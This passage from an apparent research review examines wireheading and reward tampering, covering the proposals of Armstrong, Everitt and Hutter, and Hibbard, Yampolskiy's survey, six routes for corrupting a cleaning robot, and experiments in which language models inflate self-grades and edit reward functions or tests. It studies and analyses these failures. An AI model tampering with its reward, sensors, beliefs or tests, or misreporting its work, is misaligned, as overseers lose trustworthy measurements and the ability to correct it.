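$$P(R \mid h_m) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m),$$

where $R$ is a reward function and $\mu$ ranges over the possible worlds. The right reward function is then a fact about the world, and the agent's history only helps it find out which world it is in.

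Their running example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1, and the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks the mother, and would still ask her if doing so reduced the reward by 1 point under both reward functions, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one setup, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The ordinary learner went straight for the money without asking, so it still gave banking an even chance of being the right goal. It calculated an expected reward of 4.9, but earned −0.1 by the correct reward function. A second agent pursued the goal that the mother would have given if the agent had simply gone to her, and earned 0.9. Relying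 on what the user would have said without the agent's interference works here because a default visit to the mother is easy to define and predict.

The protection also requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be open to manipulation.

### Treating reward as evidence

Because $P_2$ is hard to specify in advance and rewards are easy to give, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep using rewards in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, but treated each one as evidence about the true utility function.

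Treating reward as evidence about the utility function does not, by itself, stop the agent from maximizing reward. Suppose the agent ends up in state $s$ and observes reward $r$. It rules out every utility function that assigns $s$ a value other than $r$, so the expected utility of $s$ is $r$. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as maximizing reward.

Their chess example shows how false evidence can satisfy an agent's goal. The agent can move to a neutral position, which is worth 0, or lose the game. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that values a loss at −1, and 1/3 to a strange one that values a loss at +1. It can also tamper with its sensor to make it report a reward of 1. If the agent loses on purpose and tampers with the sensor, only the strange function fits the reward of 1 in a lost position. The agent therefore becomes certain that this function is correct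 and values the plan at 1.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by limiting which actions the agent may take. The agent has one distribution, $B$, for the rewards it expects to observe, and another, $C$, for the rewards that its beliefs about utility imply. It may take an action only if the two agree in every state that the action might lead to:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r.$$

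Losing with a rigged sensor fails this test, since a reward of 1 has probability 1 under $B$ but only 1/3 under $C$. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent limited to the permitted actions values states by its prior beliefs about utility, so it gains nothing by shifting the evidence. A loss is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$ to this agent, so it chooses the neutral position. The designers do not have to list which actions count as tampering.

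They also ran a toy experiment with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent chose only from permitted actions, all of which left the sensor intact under most settings.

The result covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and extending it to longer sequences was an open question. It also requires $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensor works properly. The designers have to ensure this, for example by calibrating them on states where they know the sensor works. The constraint removes the incentive to tamper, but the agent could still tamper by accident. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position because the agent expected to see 0 anyway.

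### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard proposed a goal that the designers fix in advance and define in terms of the world. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its interaction history, then computes utility from the variables in that model instead of directly from its observations. For example, a cleaning robot's utility would depend on how much dirt its model shows on the floor, and covering the camera would not remove that dirt from the model.

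Hibbard supports this with two worked examples. In the second, utility depends on a variable in the environment that the agent has to watch to act well, but the agent can use a delusion box to fake the observation. The agent chooses to watch the variable because doing so yields an average utility of 0.875 per step, compared with 0.5 for faking the observation.

A simple game with a lamp has the same scores and shows where the difference comes from. At each step the lamp stays as it was with probability 3/4, and otherwise a coin flip decides whether it is on or off. The agent scores 1 if it correctly guesses the lamp's present state after seeing its previous one. By always guessing "no change" it scores

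$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875.$$

An agent that shows itself a picture of a lit lamp soon loses track of the real lamp and guesses correctly whether it is lit half the time. If the game compared the guesses with the agent's observations instead of the real lamp, the agent would score a perfect 1 by showing itself the picture, and would choose to do so.

Hibbard's agent avoids delusion because it needs the information that real observations provide. If the lamp followed a fixed pattern, the agent could learn the pattern and then score perfectly without looking, so it would have no reason to keep observing. Hibbard acknowledges that his argument has this limit in deterministic worlds. Such an agent could fake its observations without lowering its score as long as the pattern held, but it would not notice if its model turned out to be wrong.

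Hibbard gives no general proof that model-based agents avoid delusion. It is also difficult to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designers can only write a specification, such as a description of dirt, and hope that something in the learned model matches it, which may not happen. Hibbard accepts that the approach will therefore fail in arbitrary environments, but expects it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world, where the designers know roughly what the model should contain.

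*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) adds an argument from introspection. Hibbard does not become a meth addict, because a model of the world predicts that addiction would destroy things Hibbard cares about now, such as health and family. One objection is that the agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard replies that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters first, such as someone dying because they mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. This reply is fair for gross errors but weaker against a model that predicts observations well without clearly representing dirt, since an agent with that model could competently pursue the wrong thing for a long time.

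Everitt and Hutter found a more direct problem, which is that a utility function can depend on the state of the world and still favor delusion. The agent's sensors are part of the world, so split the state $s$ into the sensors' distortion $d_s$ and everything else. Now define

$$u(s) = d_s(u'(s)),$$

where $u'$ is some ordinary utility function. This $u$ is the reward that the distorted sensor would report, so it reaches its maximum when the agent fixes the sensor at the maximum. An agent with this goal has a perfectly accurate model of the world and tampers anyway.

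Everitt and Hutter prove that a utility function gives the agent no incentive to falsify its evidence if it ignores the delusion $d_s$, and only a weak incentive if it depends on $d_s$ slightly. For Hibbard's agent, this means that the designers have to define the goal in terms of the floor, without reference to the camera. The problem is harder for a value learner because the bad utility function agrees with every reward the agent observes, whether or not that reward has been tampered with, so the evidence never rules it out. Its prior probability has to be low enough that it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

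### Rewards for histories and rewards for beliefs

Everitt and colleagues (2021) restated both ideas as remedies for input tampering. They treated Dewey's observation-utility maximizer as an agent with a *history-based* reward function and Hibbard's agent as one with a *belief-based* reward function.

The test case is a grid on which an agent should push a diamond into a goal area. The agent sees only the four tiles to its upper right, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it last saw in the goal area. Stepping on a certain tile lets it add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to the lens. An ordinary reinforcement learner covers its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area.

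Claim 11 of the paper is that a history-based reward function can avoid being satisfied by false evidence, provided that some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. A complete record of actions and observations shows whether the agent is following that policy, so the function can reward only that policy. On the grid, it would reward only an agent that steps up, steps right and stops. This proves that a suitable function exists, but as Everitt and colleagues admit, anyone who could write it might as well program the policy directly. A useful function would have to recognize success however the agent achieved it, so Dewey's problem of knowing which histories are good remains. A history-based function also doesn't protect against an agent that replaces it, because once replaced, the function can't penalize the agent.

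The belief-based version computes the reward from the agent's internal summary of its history, the belief state that it uses for planning. This raises a new problem, since the agent's predictive model may change through training or tampering, and the same belief state may then mean something different. Claims 12 and 13 cover two ways of planning for this:

- An agent that anticipates how a changed model will affect its later choices may have a reason to keep its present model (Claim 12). It might then resist improvements to it.
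- An agent that plans as if it would go on using its present model has no reason to influence future models (Claim 13).

Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Claim 13's solution to input tampering works only if the reward function also interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may seek out belief states that the function wrongly counts as success. The beliefs must also track progress on the task, and training a model to predict observations encourages this only if some observations reveal that progress. The grid meets this condition because the agent sees clearly at first and can remove the fake diamonds later, so knowing where the real diamond is helps it predict what it will see. But a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes. If nothing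 in the history indicates whether the floor is clean, a reward function based on the robot's beliefs can't detect whether it is.

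## Which parts of an agent can be corrupted, and has it been observed?

Basing a robot's reward on its beliefs about the world can stop it from gaining reward by covering its camera, but the robot could then tamper with its beliefs. Each protection seemed to leave another part of the agent open to tampering, so several researchers tried to list all the ways an agent could cheat. Evidence that real systems cheat came later, from small simulations and experiments on language models.

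### Yampolskiy's survey

Yampolskiy's 2014 survey lists ways a machine could cheat alongside the possible consequences. A machine might simulate a press of its reward button, swap its goal for an easier one, or award itself a million points for an action that used to earn one. It might change how it represents the world, so that part of its reward rule no longer applies to anything. It might also alter people's desires until they were happy with whatever it did. As for the consequences, a machine trying to maximize its score might turn all the matter it can reach into memory to store a longer number, or kill anyone who could interfere with its reward.

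One item on the list is a machine endlessly repeating a simple action for a small reward, like the scripts that collect points in online games. This is specification gaming, because the machine does not tamper with the reward process.

Yampolskiy also reviewed the protections that people had proposed and found weaknesses in them:

- Hiding or hardwiring the reward function, as Lenat did with Eurisko's scoring code, should work for machines below human level. A superintelligent machine could break the security, get somebody else to break it, or put pressure on its designers.
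- If the reward function resets itself after each edit, the agent can still make one temporary edit after another.
- "Utility indifference", proposed by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts an agent's rewards so that it does not care about a particular event, such as a change to its goal. The agent could get around this indirectly or through other agents.
- Competition would favor machines that do not wirehead, but a single dominant superintelligence would have no competitors.
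- Dewey's value learner might learn to value the wrong thing, and it is not obvious how to tie a utility function to the real world, as Hibbard proposed.

Yampolskiy argued mainly against the view, common among researchers at the time, that a sufficiently capable agent will refuse to corrupt itself because the result would be bad by its present goals. Yudkowsky illustrated this view with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Yampolskiy objected that this Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, while a real agent can only predict, imperfectly, what a change to its code will do.

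If the agent judges such changes correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 100 judgments right in a row is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, and for 1,000 judgments it is about 0.00004. Yampolskiy expects a superintelligent machine to make trillions of decisions per second, and so to go wrong as soon as it is turned on.

That conclusion is hasty, because few of those decisions would be about self-modification, and some errors would be harmless, such as turning down a useful change. An agent could also reject every change it had not proved useful, as the Gödel machine does, but it might then improve very slowly. If an agent instead keeps rewriting itself based on estimates, even a small error rate adds up. Yampolskiy concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for rational, self-improving machines above a certain capacity. This seems reasonable, although the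 argument shows only that such machines might corrupt themselves by mistake, not that they would want to.

### Six ways to corrupt a cleaning robot

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, looked for every part of an agent that its own actions could corrupt. They built on *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, in which Everitt and Hutter (2018) diagrammed how an agent's parts influence one another and asked which parts the agent could change. In one of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, a program that maintains a computer system finds that a number in memory tracks its reward almost perfectly. It raises the number far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system so that nothing can lower it.

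The 2018 report covered corruption of the reward, the reward function and the observations. Majha and colleagues separated the observations from the process that produces them, and added two routes through the agent's beliefs. In a cleaning robot, information about the room passes through the camera, the picture, the robot's beliefs and the scoring program before it becomes a score. The robot could interfere at six points:

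| Part | What the robot does | When this pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward signal, $r_t$ | Overwrites the score in its memory with the maximum | When it wants a high number in that memory |
| 2. Reward function, $R_t$ | Rewrites the scoring program so that everything earns the maximum | When it counts the scores that the new program will give |
| 3. Observation signal, $o_t$ | Replaces each incoming picture with one of a clean floor | When its score depends on the pictures |
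| 4. Observation function, $O_t$ | Alters the camera so that every scene produces a picture of a clean floor | When its score depends on the pictures |
| 5. Belief, $b_t$ | Edits its stored estimate of how dirty the floor is | When it wants to hold high-scoring beliefs later |
| 6. Belief-update rule, $B_t$ | Replaces its updating program with one that always concludes that the floor is clean | When it wants to hold high-scoring beliefs later |

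The robot has no reason to corrupt a part that doesn't affect its reward. In the simplest diagrams that Majha and colleagues draw, the reward depends directly on the true state of the room, so the robot gains nothing from false pictures. A real scoring program receives only sensor data, so the reward is $r_t = R_t(o_t)$ and false pictures can increase it.

Everitt and Hutter had already described an early form of current-reward-function (current-RF) optimization, which removes the agent's incentive to use the two reward routes but not its incentive to falsify pictures.

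The six routes don't cover everything. Majha and colleagues assume that the designers write the reward function in advance and nobody updates it. The first version of the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues appeared less than two months later and cites Majha and colleagues among the work it builds on. It adds tampering with the user's feedback and raises the possibility that an agent could manipulate its own time steps. A robot that earns points at every step could get more by speeding up the steps whenever its reward is high.

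### Would a robot edit its beliefs?

The two belief routes challenge Hibbard's proposal to score an agent by its model of the world. If the reward is $R_t(b_t)$, a robot that can edit its own memory could write in whatever belief scores highest.

Majha and colleagues weren't sure that exact Bayesian updating would prevent this, because a robot could update its beliefs perfectly and then overwrite the result.

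According to Everitt and colleagues, whether the robot has a reason to do this depends on which beliefs it uses to evaluate its plans. Suppose the floor has ten patches of dirt, the robot can clean one per step, and at each of the next ten steps it loses 1 point for every patch that remains. If it uses its present beliefs to predict the real floor, cleaning scores $-(9 + 8 + \ldots + 0) = -45$. Convincing itself that the floor is clean and then doing nothing scores −100, because it predicts that all ten patches will still be there, so it cleans. If it instead predicted what it would *believe* at each step, it would edit its beliefs at once, because that would score 0.

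The first version of the paper claims that none of the agents it considers has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs, because they all plan with their current beliefs. These agents all use an explicit model of the world, and Everitt and colleagues note that the question may be more subtle for agents without one.

The claim also covers the planner and the world model together. When engineers train a planner against a learned model, the planner often finds plans that the model wrongly scores highly. Everitt and colleagues think this problem may be less dangerous than the others, because an agent that exploits errors in its own model will usually be ineffective in the real world.

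### Tests in a gridworld

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes a browser-based simulator in which approximations of AIXI explore small mazes, looking for a dispenser that gives rewards. In one demonstration, Aslanides added a blue tile that makes the agent's sensors report the largest reward the program can handle, about $10^{16}$, whatever the agent does. The agent, which planned six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser until the tile came within that range, then headed straight for the tile and did nothing useful afterwards.

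Majha and colleagues used the simulator to test the first four routes, but not the two belief routes, on grids from 7 to 20 cells wide. They reused Aslanides's tile for the reward signal and made variants of it for the other three routes. One variant made the agent see reward dispensers wherever it went. The agents sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead, but they took it consistently when they planned far enough ahead.

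These tests are weak evidence of whether a real system would tamper. The experimenters put the opportunity on the grid, and the agent's model must already have predicted what the tile would do, or the agent would not have headed straight for it. Each move loses only a few points, so any agent that maximizes reward and looks far enough ahead will go to a tile worth $10^{16}$. The result does illustrate that better planning can make tampering more likely, since the agents with short horizons missed the tile.

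Majha and colleagues also tried to define which agents are vulnerable to wireheading. They compare an agent that can affect its own parts with a dualistic agent, which can affect only the outside world. If $\Pi_P(q)$ and $\Pi_D(q)$ are the sets of policies for these two agents in an environment $q$, the first agent is "wirehead-vulnerable" if

$$\Pi_D(q) \neq \Pi_P(q)$$

in every environment that meets a technical condition. It is "strongly" vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common.

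They admit that this definition may include helpful behavior. For example, it counts a robot as wireheading when it recalibrates a faulty camera to find more dirt, because the robot is acting on its own parts, which a dualistic robot could not do. The definition is also too narrow, because it requires the two sets to differ in *every* qualifying environment. An agent that tampered in all but one of them would not count as vulnerable.

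### Does a system trained by reward want reward?

So far, the theory has mostly assumed an agent that chooses its actions to maximize reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a system with rewards does not usually produce such an agent. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which use reward to make a system more likely to repeat the actions that earned the reward. This process does not require the system to want reward or even to know that reward exists.

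Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to put the trash there, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. Later, the robot learns about the button and realizes that pressing the button itself would make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to collect trash. Because it cares about collecting trash, it leaves the button alone. This is the goal-preservation argument applied to a goal that came from training rather than from the designers.

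Turner argues that selecting systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that goes along with reward. If robots earn reward only by reaching the one red object in a room, a robot that wants red objects will do as well in training as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for genetic fitness but did not give them the goal of maximizing it.

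Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, because its formula explicitly maximizes reward, but knows of no real system that would become more like AIXI with further training. If Turner is right, Ring and Orseau's conclusions may be correct for the agents they describe but a poor guide to trained systems.

The argument still allows for wireheading in some cases. A system that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is pursuing reward, however its designers trained it. A robot might also press the button by accident early in training, and the reward would then reinforce pressing it. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee the effects of pressing it.

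Language models are a harder case, because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner had not analyzed this in 2022, and conceded in December 2025 that training could strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already had. Turner still predicted that reinforcement learning would not spontaneously make a model seek reward for its own sake.

### Language models that grade themselves

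Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when the grade a model gives itself determines its reward. They begin with a short proof. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a tampering action is always available and always earns 1, and honest actions earn at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Each honest step then earns, on average, at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ less than tampering would. If honest actions earn at most 0.6 on average, for example, the agent gives up an average of at least 0.4 per honest step. Its situation is much like that of Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner when it is certain that a delusion box exists.

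They then trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries by comparing their wording with a reference summary. Training lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, one of the policy-gradient methods that Turner's essay covers. There were three conditions:

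- **Control:** The model answers, and an external score of the answer is its reward.
- **Honest:** The model answers and then grades itself, but the external score is still its reward.
- **Selfgrade:** The model answers and then grades itself, and its own grade is its reward.

When Llama summarized articles in the Control condition, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. In the Selfgrade condition, its reward was about 0.95 but its accuracy was about 0.05.

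Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so tying the reward to the grade accounts for about 0.37 of it. They attribute the other 0.55 to overconfidence, but part of it may come from the scoring, because ROUGE can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference summary. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and close to zero or negative in the Honest condition.

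The low accuracy is weaker evidence than the inflated grades, because the reward in the Selfgrade condition doesn't depend on the answer and so training gives the model no reason to improve it. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, more likely because it kept an ability it already had. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up, but correct answers were not rewarded in this condition.

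Africa and Ting call this behavior wireheading because the model controls the measurement of its own performance. It resembles input tampering, since the reward is based on a grade of the answer and the model supplies a false grade. But the experimenters let the model set the grade, so it did not have to interfere with any code or equipment, and one could equally call this specification gaming of a very bad reward rule.

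The experiment also doesn't show whether the models were pursuing reward. REINFORCE makes a model more likely to give itself a high grade each time doing so earns a high reward, so the model would learn to do this even if it had no concept of reward.

Africa and Ting conclude that, for models of this size, separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate the grade. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades anyway if it realized that people used those grades to decide whether to deploy it.

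*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) tested tampering more directly. Anthropic trained versions of its model Claude in stages to see whether they would modify their own reward function. This is tampering in the strict sense, and the models did it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, even though the training encouraged cheating. Turner counts the result as support for the 2022 essay.

Turner also argues that nearly all the "reward hacking" people have seen in language models is specification gaming. For example, a model may write a program that prints the answers a test expects instead of solving the problem. This is gaming because the test still works as designed. A model that edited the test would be tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, whatever its motive.

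Even frequent tampering would not refute Turner's claim, which is about what trained systems want. A model might edit a test because it wants to finish the task, or because training happened to reward similar edits. To find out whether it wants reward, researchers would have to make it choose between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward.
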